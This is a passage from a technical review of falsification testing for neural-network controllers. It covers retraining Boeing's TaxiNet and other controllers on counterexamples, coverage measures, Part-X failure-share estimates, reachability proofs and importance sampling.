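Fremont and colleagues trained three new networks with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original, so the comparison measures the effect of which images were used, not how many. They tested the networks on conditions from the general Scenic program that had exposed the original failures.

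| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the same program (Halton sampling) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The largest gain, from 55 to 82 per cent, came from retraining on new images that covered the same range of times, weather and positions as the tests, rather than on counterexamples. Performance then no longer depended on the time of day, either overall or within any one cloud type. Falsification had shown that the network needed more varied training images.

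Halton sampling hardly changed the success rate, which rose from 82 to 83 per cent. With 4,000 test runs, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way, so the rise could be chance. The drop in runway departures, from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent, is far too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. It could still be due to chance in training, because the study reports results for only one network per method, and two networks trained on equally good images can perform differently. Training several networks with each method would show whether the even spacing helped.

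Neither network handled the intersection well. For the last network in the table, Fremont and colleagues therefore changed where the training images came from:

| Stretch of runway | Share in the general program | Share in the weighted set |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

Planes that started near the intersection rarely left the runway, but they typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Most of those runs presumably still broke the 1.5 m requirement, so some of the overall gain may have come from the start of the runway. Elsewhere the network did worse than the other two retrained networks, which is unsurprising because the size of the training set was fixed and the other 1,200 m of runway supplied only a quarter as many images as before.

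Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might be necessary. They call the remaining 14 per cent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. They also note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

More training images may not be enough at the intersection. The network works from one image at a time, and an image in which the markings are barely visible may not contain the information it needs. A system that stored the centreline's position from a second earlier would have an easier task.

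### Retraining on the failures themselves

People chose the shares in the weighted set after looking at the plots. Fremont and colleagues also showed that a program can find the weak spots by itself. They ran VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which shifts its sampling towards failures, on the 82 per cent network for about 1,200 simulations.

By the end, the sampler placed 79 per cent of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, 16 per cent between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5 per cent in the first 200 m. About 1 per cent fell in the remaining 1,400 m. The sampler had found the three stretches where the network did worst without using a map of the airport.

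The obvious next step is to train on images from this learned distribution. An appendix to the full version of the paper gives the result. Fremont and colleagues took the 82 per cent network and its training images, added 20 per cent more images, and trained for 20 further passes through the data. They did this with three kinds of extra image:

| Extra images | Met the requirement afterwards |
|---|---|
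| More from the general program | 85% |
| From the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| From the intersection, 1,350–1,550 m | 73% |

Adding failures to the training data left the network's performance unchanged, and adding only intersection images made it considerably worse, with 27 per cent of test runs failing. Only 10 per cent of runs start in the 200 m stretch around the intersection. Even if all of those failed, at least 17 per cent of all runs must have started elsewhere and failed. The network had already performed worst around the intersection, so the extra training probably damaged its performance on ordinary runway.

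The proportions do not support the explanation that the enlarged training set contained too many intersection images. The 200 m stretch supplied 10 per cent of the old images and all the extra ones, or 25 per cent of the enlarged set. The weighted set used to train the 86 per cent network had about the same share from this stretch, since half its images came from the 400 m around the intersection.

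The two networks differed in other ways. One was made by further training an existing network, while the other learned from a new training set that also included more images from either side of the intersection and from the start of the runway. The experiment does not show which difference mattered.

The row for general images shows that adding the same number of ordinary images helped more than adding the failures did. Fremont and colleagues credit the larger training set for the improvement to 85 per cent. Some of it could also come from the 20 extra training passes, since the study had no network trained for longer without new images.

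The design of the comparison also favours general images, because the tests came from the same program as those images and measured average performance over the same mix of conditions. An engineer who cared most about runway intersections would want the success rate there, and might rank the three networks differently. The study also covered only one system, on one runway, after one round of retraining. Fremont and colleagues left repeating the cycle to future work, so the study does not show whether the failure rate would keep falling or level off.

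### Later work on similar taxiing networks

Several later studies used a smaller network that steers a simulated Cessna along a runway at Grant County International Airport. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) required the network to keep the plane on the runway and to guide it towards the centre. The results show what the testers of Boeing's network could have missed, although they do not carry over directly to that network.

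Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, mapped the starting states from which this plane leaves the runway, defined as getting 10 m or more from the centreline. They laid a grid over the plane's offset, heading and distance along the runway, with 101 values of each. At every grid point they rendered one image and recorded the steering command. They then used these commands to work backwards from the runway's edge and calculate which starting states end in failure. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while they estimated that simulating a full run from every grid point would take more than 67 days.

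They repeated the calculation with the true position in place of the network's estimates, as Fremont and colleagues had done for single runs. Some starts close to the edge still fail because the plane cannot turn in time. Errors in the network's estimates cause the failures in the rest of the failure region.

At 110 m along the runway, that region was surprisingly large. The network had mistaken a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the plane towards it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the plane taxied safely. It also succeeded from the same start at night, when the strip was too dark to see. From other starts, darkness hid the centreline, so the plane failed at night but not in the morning.

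A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the strip failure once. A failure that rare would occur about 28 times in 4,000 random runs, too few to shift the typical robustness in a plot against a single parameter. Fremont and colleagues' method is good at exposing failures that depend mainly on one condition, such as the intersection, but a failure that requires a particular combination of place, offset and heading could go unnoticed in the error table.

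In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) then retrained the network on images from its failure regions, taken in the morning and at night on the same runway. They added these images to the original training set, repeating them to give them enough weight.

The failure region shrank by 20 per cent. On a second runway, the network's estimates improved by 10 per cent over 125 runs, but from some starts the retrained network did worse than the original. It also failed where another runway merges from the right, which the added images did not show.

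This looks more encouraging than the 2020 appendix, where adding failures brought no gain. However, Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a comparison network on the same number of extra ordinary images, so it is unclear whether the failure images helped more than ordinary ones would have. Their measure was also much easier to meet, because the network had to keep the plane on the runway rather than within 1.5 m of the centreline.

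They also tried adding a safeguard without changing the network. A second network examines each image, and if the image resembles those that precede a failure, the plane slows by 0.01 m/s. This cut the failure region from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent of the space, a reduction of 42 per cent.

Some of that reduction may come from delaying runway exits rather than preventing them, because the calculation covers only 10 seconds. The plane starts at 5 m/s, and at 25 images a second it would still be rolling at 2.5 m/s after 10 seconds even if the second network flagged every image, so it could still leave the runway later.

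Attempts to prove such a system safe have to simplify the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how earlier researchers replaced it with a small network that generates a runway image from the plane's offset, its heading and two further numbers that represent other variation. They divided the starting conditions into 128 by 128 cells and ran verification tools on the result. Such a proof applies to the real images only as far as the generator reproduces them, and the generator could easily leave out a painted strip that appears at one place on the runway.

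The 2020 study did not search over camera faults, so its success rates do not cover them. When He and colleagues tested ACT, poor brightness and contrast settings sent the plane off the runway. A black square 10 pixels wide, representing dirt or an insect on the lens, had little effect in most of the image but a drastic effect in a few areas near the horizon and the front wheel. One run in the brightness tests failed because the plane had run out of fuel and never moved.

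## Coverage: what a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a tester runs 1,500 simulations of a controller and none of them breaks the requirement. The conclusion the tester can draw depends on how the program chose the simulations. If it drew each one independently and uniformly from the search space, the tester can easily calculate an upper limit on the fraction of the space where the controller fails. That calculation does not apply to guided falsifiers, because they use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. For these, the tester needs some other measure of what the search covered.

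### The chance of missing every failure

If counterexamples fill a fraction $p$ of the search space, one uniform draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws all miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

A controller that fails in one configuration per thousand ($p = 0.001$) has a 22 per cent chance of passing all $N = 1{,}500$ tests.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on $p$, the fraction of the space that fails, when $N$ simulations find no failures. Setting $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/N$, or 0.2 per cent for 1,500 simulations. If more than 0.2 per cent of the space failed, those simulations would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million simulations.

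The formula does not include the number of parameters. Twenty control points with two possible values each give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ signals, and 1,500 simulations can cover at most 0.14 per cent of them. The limit on the failing share is still 0.2 per cent, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. But that limit allows up to about 2,100 failing signals, any of which could cause an accident.

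A guided search does not sample points uniformly or independently. If the lowest robustness of the invented plane at 3.30 pm had been 0.01, and so still positive, a cross-entropy search would have run most of its simulations in the afternoon and found no failure, however badly the plane taxied at 7 am. But if robustness slopes smoothly down to a single lowest point, a guided search that reaches this point and finds it positive is better evidence than the same number of random runs. The tester cannot tell from the number of simulations which case applies.

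Searches with different random seeds are independent, so the arithmetic does apply to whole searches. If 30 searches all find nothing, the optimiser's success rate is probably below 10 per cent per search. This limit applies only to the optimiser, and a poor optimiser can have a low success rate even on a controller that fails often. Song and colleagues saw this happen with two neural engine controllers, and they count a controller as falsifiable if any one algorithm falsifies it.

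As a simple precaution, the tester can reserve some of the simulations for uniform random sampling. If 500 of the 1,500 simulations are random and all 500 pass, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.6 per cent of the search space fails, whichever points the guided search tested.

### Spread over parameters and over states

The simplest way to measure coverage, meaning how evenly the tests fill the parameter ranges, is to divide each range into intervals and count how many of the resulting cells contain a test. This works well for a single parameter, since 1,500 simulations can test a 12-hour day every 29 seconds. For TaxiNet's six parameters, 1,500 simulations are enough for a grid with three values of each parameter (729 simulations) but not four (4,096). Tuncali and colleagues reduced the number of tests by covering only pairs of values, but such tests can miss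 a failure that needs three particular values at once.

Evenly spaced tests prove that no failure exists only if the robustness cannot change much between neighbouring tests. Suppose an engineer knows that the robustness changes by at most 0.2 for each metre the plane's start moves. If every possible start lies within half a metre of a test that scored above 0.1, then no start fails. Engineers rarely have such a limit, because a slightly harder press on the brake can make a gearbox change down, and a slightly different position can make a network mistake a painted strip for the centreline.

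Varied inputs can also produce similar behaviour, so some testers measure which states the system reached. For the car with the automatic transmission, they could divide speed and engine speed into ranges and count the combinations that occurred in each gear. This measure reveals gaps that parameter coverage misses. For example, a tester who joined the throttle's control points with straight lines could fill the parameter space evenly without producing the sudden throttle movement that the air-fuel requirement applies to.

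Ernst and Fejlek's search aims for varied outputs and ignores robustness. Its success supports using state coverage to guide a search, but it is weaker support for using the percentage covered as a measure of safety, partly because nobody knows which combinations the system can reach. If a car can never do 100 km/h in first gear, an empty cell for that combination is not a gap in the testing. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) note in *Part-X* that even searches driven by coverage do not settle what to conclude when they find nothing.

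### Neuron activation over time

For a learned controller, testers can also measure how much of the neurons' activity their tests cover. Programmers have long measured what share of a program's statements or branches their tests execute. From 2017, researchers adapted the idea to neural networks, for example by counting the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods. These methods rely on the assumption that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to expose errors. The survey lists the connection between this kind of coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

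Tests can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss a failure. Suppose a controller contains a neuron that outputs the plane's offset to the right of the centreline, and zero when the plane is on the left. One test half a metre to the right and one half a metre to the left cover both states of the neuron, but they miss the failure if the controller steers wrongly only beyond 3 m.

In a control loop, the network runs many times per simulation, and the order of its outputs matters. *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* therefore proposes three kinds of measure. The first records whether a neuron becomes active at some time in the run, the second whether it stays active for a given duration, and the third how its activation changes over time. For example, a neuron might output 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 at six successive control steps. With a threshold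 of 0.5, it becomes active and stays active for three steps but not four. If the third measure counts jumps of at least 0.6 between steps, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 qualifies. A measure that ignores time would treat this run the same as one in which the neuron is active for a single step.

In preliminary experiments on an adaptive cruise control system, taking this coverage into account raised the falsification rate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a full falsifier in *FalsifAI*. According to Guo and colleagues, the tool nests two search loops, using coverage to explore new behaviour of the network and robustness to move towards a violation.

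The cruise-control result is evidence that neuron coverage can improve a search, at least on one type of system with small networks. Some of the benefit may come from trying more varied inputs, which a tester could also do without looking inside the network. The result is a higher falsification rate on controllers that do fail, so it does not establish that, of two controllers with no known failure, the one with 95 per cent neuron coverage is safer than the one with 60 per cent.

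### How Part-X estimates the failing share

Part-X, one of the optimisers in PSY-TaLiRo, estimates the quantity that the random-sampling formula limits, the falsifying volume. It divides the search space into boxes and tries to label each one as satisfying or violating the requirement:

1. It starts with the whole search space as one box.
2. In each unlabelled box it simulates a few well-spread points and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness. This is a statistical model like the one in Bayesian optimisation, and it gives each prediction a standard deviation.
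3. It adds simulations where the model makes a new lowest value seem most promising, and refits the model.
4. It estimates the lowest and highest robustness in the box, allowing for the model's uncertainty. If even the cautious estimate of the lowest value is above zero, it labels the box satisfying. If even the cautious estimate of the highest value is below zero, it labels the box violating.
5. It cuts each remaining box in two along a randomly chosen parameter and repeats the process. Labelled boxes still receive some simulations, and a box loses its label if new results contradict it.
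6. It stops when the budget runs out, when every box has a label or when the boxes are too small to cut. It then uses the models to estimate what fraction of the space has negative robustness.

For example, if the model predicts a robustness of at least 0.5 everywhere in a box, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the cautious lowest value is about 0.3 and the box counts as satisfying. Using a separate model for each box helps with systems that change abruptly, because a gear change at the edge of one box need not distort the predictions in the next. The program can also analyse another falsifier's simulations instead of running its own, so a tester can use it to examine a search that found nothing.

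Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on how much of the space Part-X mislabels. The proofs assume that the space can be divided into regions within which the robustness is bounded and varies smoothly. They also assume that the settings controlling how quickly each Gaussian process can vary are known, but Part-X estimates them from the data. With the wrong settings, a Gaussian process can interpolate smoothly between simulated points and miss a network failure that lies between them.

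The proven limits are also weak for realistic budgets. For a box with $n$ simulations, the probability that the wrongly labelled part stays within a chosen tolerance is at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a significance level and $P$ is a probability taken from the model. In the most favourable case $P$ is 1, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 40 simulations $\delta$ is 0.28. The limits multiply across boxes, so for ten boxes the guaranteed probability is $0.72^{10}$, or less than 4 per cent. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.01 would take about 1,900 simulations in every box. In practice a tester has to rely on the estimates themselves.

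On three test functions of two variables, those estimates came within 4 per cent of the values from random sampling. Pedrielli and colleagues then tested a conventional controller that should stop an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They searched over the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and repeated the search from several starting altitudes. Each row of the table summarises 50 runs of Part-X with up to 5,000 simulations each. For comparison, they used 250,000 uniform random samples.

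| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Lowest altitude found (ft) | Estimated failing share, per million | Upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | −38.5 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | −0.45 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | −0.04 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 | – |

At 2,300 feet, random sampling estimated the share at 679 per million, very close to Part-X's 687. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no crash, so Part-X was the better falsifier there too.

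Part-X's estimates are less reliable near zero. The lowest altitude found rises by one foot for every foot added to the starting altitude, and it would cross zero at a starting altitude of about 2,338.44 feet. Starting from 2,338.5 feet, there are probably no counterexamples, but Part-X still estimates three per million. Starting from 2,338 feet, 35 runs found an actual crash, which proves that the requirement can fail, but the printed lower bound is zero.

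The printed bounds match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the estimates from the 50 runs, cut off at zero. This range shows how much Part-X's estimate varies from run to run. If all the runs share the same modelling error, the range can be narrow and still miss the true value.

### Checking the competition's bounds

Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's bounds for most of the falsification competition's benchmarks but do not analyse them in depth. The random sampling results in the same report allow a rough check of these bounds. The last column of the next table shows the number of successful random searches divided by the total number of simulations, counting each failed search as 1,500 simulations. Where no random search succeeded, the column shows the 95 per cent limit from the $3/N$ rule. All the rows use the fixed signal format except the F-16, which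 has no input signals.

| Requirement | Part-X successes in ten | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Share suggested by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox holds second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Five cars in a line keep gaps above 7.5 (CCx) | 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| F-16 stays above the ground | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0.7% |
| Steam condenser keeps its pressure | 0 | 0 to 0.0027% | under 0.02% |
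| Car stays below 120 for 20 s | 10 | 0 to 0.056% | under 0.02% |
| Magnet settles near its target (NN) | 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Car stays below 35 for 4 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10 | 5.8 to 19.4% | 0.6% |

With ten random searches per row, the shares could be wrong by a factor of about two. An error of that size is too small to explain the mismatches in the first three rows and the last row.

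In the first two rows, the upper bound is zero even though Part-X found a violation in every run. A failing share too small for the program to register is an unlikely explanation, because 1.3 per cent of the search space is not tiny. Rounding is also unlikely, because the competition's table prints values as small as 0.0027 per cent. Under the competition's settings, the program estimates the share from only 10,000 points (20 batches of 500), but if the models were right, about 130 of those points would fail the gearbox requirement and about seven would fail the CCx requirement.

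That leaves model error as the most likely cause. For CCx, the fixed format gives throttle and brake 20 values each, or 40 parameters, and Part-X had 2,000 simulations. With so many parameters, a Gaussian process fitted to data containing an isolated counterexample may predict negative robustness only very close to it, where none of the 10,000 points falls. Pedrielli and colleagues had left larger numbers of parameters to future work. For the gearbox, robustness probably jumps whenever the gears change, and smooth models represent jumps badly. If all ten runs then estimate a share of zero, a bound based on the differences between them is also zero.

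The F-16 row needs a different explanation. Part-X found no crash, while the Bayesian optimiser in the same toolbox found one in each of its ten searches, after 123 simulations on average, and random sampling needed 147. If 0.7 per cent of the space fails, the chance that 2,000 uniform draws would all miss is about one in a million. Part-X does not sample uniformly, but ten runs without a crash still suggest that it was run on a different set-up, for example with a higher starting altitude. In the tests by Pedrielli and colleagues, the aircraft never crashed from 2,400 feet. The competition's validation program did not yet support this benchmark, so it could not detect such a difference.

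The bounds in the last row are too high. If at least 5.8 per cent of the space failed, random sampling would need at most 17 simulations on average to find a failure. It needed 157, and Part-X needed 154. One possible reason is that the models are very uncertain in boxes with few simulations, so a cautious estimate counts many points as failures even though most of them would pass.

For the magnet, the bounds are 0 to 13.6 per cent with the fixed format and 48.4 to 88.0 per cent when the Part-X team designed the signals. The network was the same in both cases. The falsifying volume depends on both the controller and the search space, so a tester can change it greatly by choosing different signals. But the higher range looks doubtful. If nearly half the signals caused a violation, Part-X should have found one after about two simulations, but it took 15 on average.

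A tester who uses Part-X should therefore also run a few hundred uniform random simulations and compare the two estimates. An upper bound of zero indicates that the models found no failing region, but it does not prove that none exists.

### Proving that a small loop is safe

Reachability tools can provide the proof that a search cannot. A tool starts with a set of initial states instead of a single one. At each control step, it computes a set containing every command the network could output for the current states, then a set containing every state the plant could reach under those commands. If none of these state sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the initial set can reach one, because the sets include every state that such a run could reach.

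The sets have to be simple shapes, so they also contain states that the system cannot reach. This excess can grow with every step until the set overlaps the unsafe region, even if every real run is safe. The tool then returns "unknown". Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but multiplies the computation.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe what four such tools could prove in this year's competition for neural controllers. The 12 benchmarks use networks with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Four of them show the range of results:

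| System | Initial states | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that follows another car | Positions within ranges of 1 and 20, speeds within ranges of 0.2 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, each in under 4 s |
| Quadrotor that climbs to a set altitude | Position and velocity within ±0.4 in each direction | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, JuliaReach only for ranges a hundredth as wide |
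| Cart that balances a pole | Position and angle within ±0.1, their rates within ±0.05 | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only for ranges 40 per cent as wide |
| Spacecraft that docks with another | Both coordinates from 70 to 106, velocities within ±0.28 | 40 s | No tool proved it, JuliaReach succeeded for half the velocity range |

For the cart, 40 per cent of the width in each of four variables is only 2.6 per cent of the volume of initial states. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to compute the set of reachable states through 500 control steps, and the overestimate accumulates. For the spacecraft, the simulations look stable, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance, which the tools handle badly. So neither an "unknown" result nor an unsuccessful search is evidence about whether a controller is safe.

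How engineers train a network can affect verification time as much as the network's size does. One benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture that steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained the first on single states and the second on whole sets of states, to make the second less sensitive to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

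Proof and falsification also work well together. CORA first simulates random runs, and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. For a model airplane and a double pendulum, JuliaReach needed only one starting state, with every variable at its highest value, to show that each controller breaks its requirement. Breach's strategy of testing the corners first would probably have found the same failures.

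A proof depends on the equations it starts from. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously, but the benchmarks specify that it updates its command at intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, and immrax found that it fails. Each result can be correct for its own version of the system, so an engineer has to check which version matches the real controller. For a network that reads camera images, there are usually no equations to start from, so the proof has to rely on a simplified model of the camera.

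### How often the system will fail in use

Pedrielli and colleagues interpret the falsifying volume as "the probability that a falsifying input exists". That wording can mislead, because a falsifying input certainly exists if any positive share of the space fails. The volume also doesn't give the probability of failure in service, unless every point in the search space is equally likely to occur there.

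Failure-probability estimation replaces the uniform distribution with a realistic one. Suppose a controller fails only when the plane taxis between 3.24 and 3.36 pm, which is 1.7 per cent of a search space that runs from 6 am to 6 pm. If one flight in a thousand taxis in that window, the failure probability is 0.1 per cent. If a tenth of flights do, it is 10 per cent, although the controller and its falsifying volume are the same. Adaptive stress testing also uses a realistic distribution, but it looks for the most likely failure rather than the total probability of all failures.

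The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to draw conditions from the realistic distribution and count the failures. This takes many simulations when failures are rare. A tester needs about 100 failures to get a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value, so if the probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million simulations.

Importance sampling needs fewer simulations because it draws dangerous conditions more often and gives each failure less weight. The weight is the condition's probability density under the realistic distribution divided by its density under the program's sampling distribution. Suppose flights are evenly spread over the day, and the program draws times from a normal distribution around 3.12 pm with a standard deviation of 42 minutes. About 104 of 1,000 draws then fall in the failing window, against 17 with uniform sampling. Each of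 the 104 counts as about 0.16 of a failure, which gives the correct failure rate of 1.7 per cent with a smaller random error.

The method can miss a failure in the same way that a guided search can. If the plane also failed for 12 minutes around 7 am, the true probability would be 3.3 per cent. The program would almost never draw a time near 7 am, so its estimate would stay at 1.7 per cent, and repeated runs would give nearly the same wrong answer. Mixing in some draws from the realistic distribution protects against this. The realistic distribution must also be based on evidence, and for a new system there may be few records of the conditions it meets.

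### Conditions that nobody included

Each of these measures, including a proof, applies only to the conditions the tester allowed to vary. The cruise-control proof covers a lead car that slows under one fixed braking command, so a lead car that brakes harder could still cause a collision. Testing every point in TaxiNet's search space would give 100 per cent coverage and still miss camera-brightness failures like those He and colleagues found in a very similar system.

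Analyzing the simulation results cannot reveal a missing parameter, because it has the same value in every run. Testers have to use other sources, such as incident reports, recordings from real operation, and maintenance crews' accounts of what goes wrong with the cameras. Any condition that varies in these sources but stays fixed in the simulator is a candidate for the next search.

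## Does retraining on counterexamples close the gaps?

Engineers who find a counterexample usually want to train the controller on it so that the failure disappears. In the TaxiNet study this did not help: extra ordinary images raised the success rate from 82 to 85 per cent, while images from the network's weak spots left it at 82 or cut it to 73. Other experiments have had better results. The argument for retraining has four premises:

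- The counterexamples represent the failures that matter.
- Training on them also corrects the controller under similar conditions.
- The training does not damage the controller's behaviour elsewhere.
- A new search would expose any failures that remain.

If all four are true, an engineer can alternate between searching and training until the search finds no more counterexamples, and the controller will then have no important failures left in the search space.

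### Which failures the search supplies

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) retrained SqueezeDet, a car detector rather than a controller, and compared several ways of collecting failures. A program placed one to three cars on a picture of a road and varied 14 quantities, including the background, the cars' positions and the brightness. Because the program placed the cars, the right answer was known for every image. After training on 1,500 random images from this program, the network had a precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of cars it detected) above 98 per cent on 750 others.

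The researchers then searched for images on which precision or recall fell below 75 per cent. About one random image in a hundred qualified. With each of several samplers they collected 1,500 such counterexamples, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they also trained a network on cropped, flipped or blurred copies of the original images. The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, averaged over five experiments.

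| Images added to the training set | Tested on random counterexamples | Tested on cross-entropy counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 and 74 | 37 and 49 |
| Altered copies of old images | 69 and 81 | 39 and 51 |
| Random counterexamples | 76 and 87 | 59 and 72 |
| Halton counterexamples | 79 and 87 | 56 and 67 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 78 and 78 | 61 and 70 |

The choice of sampler affected what the network learned. After training on cross-entropy counterexamples, the network detected 78 per cent of the cars in the random counterexamples, fewer than it did after training on altered copies. The cross-entropy images were probably too similar to one another. Training on random counterexamples, which came from the whole space, worked about as well on the cross-entropy test images as training on cross-entropy counterexamples. A sampler that finds failures quickly may therefore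 be a poor source of training data.

Engineers can look for patterns in the failures from one search and use them to choose training images. Dreossi and colleagues analysed their error table and found that white Porsches and narrow forest bridges, among other features, often appeared in failures. When they restricted the sampler to such conditions, it found 329 failures in 10,000 images, against 103 for uniform sampling. Training on only 250 of the resulting images gave a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 87 per cent on the random counterexamples, almost the same as training on 750 random ones. They don't report results on the cross-entropy test images, which were the hardest, so this smaller set may have left out some kinds of failure. VerifAI, also by Dreossi and colleagues, offers three ways to choose training images from an error table: picking rows at random, picking the most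 similar rows, or generating new images along the directions in which the failures vary most.

A counterexample is also of little use for training if no controller could have avoided the failure. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a car following another. They always started the lead car at least a safe distance ahead, calculated by assuming that both cars can brake at 10 m/s² and that the follower reacts within 0.3 seconds. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s must then start at least 34 m back.

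*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* takes a similar precaution by requiring the other ship to obey the traffic rules too. It uses only one other ship because the rules can conflict when there are more. For example, a ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it may also have to turn to give way to a third ship.

### Whether the correction carries over

A retrained network usually does better on its predecessor's failures even if training on the counterexamples had no effect. Suppose two networks are trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Each fails on 1 per cent of all images, and half of their failures are the same. The second network passes half of the first one's counterexamples even though it is no more reliable overall.

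The gains in the SqueezeDet table probably include some of this effect, because all the test images were failures of the original network. Training on random counterexamples raised precision on other random counterexamples by 15 points and recall by 12, but the gains over the network trained on altered copies were only 7 and 6 points. These smaller gains are still real, but the altered copies showed no new scenes. A better control, like the one in the TaxiNet study, would have been a network trained on 750 new ordinary images.

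For an image, the simulator can supply the right answer. For a crash it usually can't, because the mistake may have occurred several seconds earlier and nobody knows which action would have been best. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the controller try different actions in the failing scenario. Wang and colleagues used this approach for two controllers, a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control:

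1. The controller trains for 200,000 steps in recorded motorway traffic.
2. S-TaLiRo then looks for starting conditions and movements of the lead car that make the controller collide or drive backwards.
3. The controller trains further on these scenarios.
4. After every ten training updates, S-TaLiRo computes ten new scenarios against the current controller.

They compared this method with training in recorded traffic alone and with training against a second neural network that controlled the lead car and learned to lower the controller's reward. They trained ten controllers with each method and tested each controller in 28,037 recorded scenarios it had not trained on and 28,037 random ones. The table gives the average percentage of scenarios that ended in a collision.

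| Training | Braking, recorded traffic | Braking, random traffic | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59 | 6.05 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Against a second network | 2.70 | 3.59 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Against S-TaLiRo | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

The braking assistant's collisions in recorded traffic fell from about 1,290 to four. These scenarios were not selected by S-TaLiRo, so the controller had learned more than how to handle particular counterexamples. The comparison was also reasonably controlled, since the first group trained on ordinary traffic with the same settings.

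Counterexamples probably helped the braking assistant so much more than TaxiNet because the two controllers learned differently. TaxiNet's network could learn from every image, since each was labeled with the correct position. The braking assistant received a reward of −1 for a collision or for driving backwards and 0 otherwise, so it learned very little from a run with neither. S-TaLiRo supplied many situations that lead to a collision, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

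Wang and colleagues think the second network did worse as an opponent because it looked for low rewards rather than dangerous scenarios. That explanation is unconvincing for the braking assistant, because only collisions and driving backwards lowered the reward. More likely, the second network learned nothing from a near miss, whereas S-TaLiRo could use the robustness to get closer to a collision. The two opponents also used different search methods, so the experiment does not prove that robustness made the difference.

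The braking assistant's low collision rate does not show that it drives usefully, because its reward did not penalise stopping and staying still. The cruise control's result is better evidence of useful driving, because it lost reward if it drove more slowly than the lead car while keeping a safe distance.

No amount of training helps if the network doesn't receive the information it needs. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) raises this objection to earlier work using a feedforward network, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Whether a run satisfies a temporal requirement generally depends on its history. If a ship must turn within 75 seconds of meeting another, for example, the controller needs some record of when the encounter began. Without that record, the network couldn't determine how much time remained, however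 many late turns an engineer added to the training set. The solution is to give the network a memory, as the maritime researchers did.

### Damage elsewhere

Adding counterexamples changes the mix of conditions in the training set. Dreossi and colleagues added 750 counterexamples to 1,500 ordinary images, so failures made up a third of the new set, although only about 1 per cent of random images were failures. A network retrained on this set might adapt to the failures and do worse on everything else.

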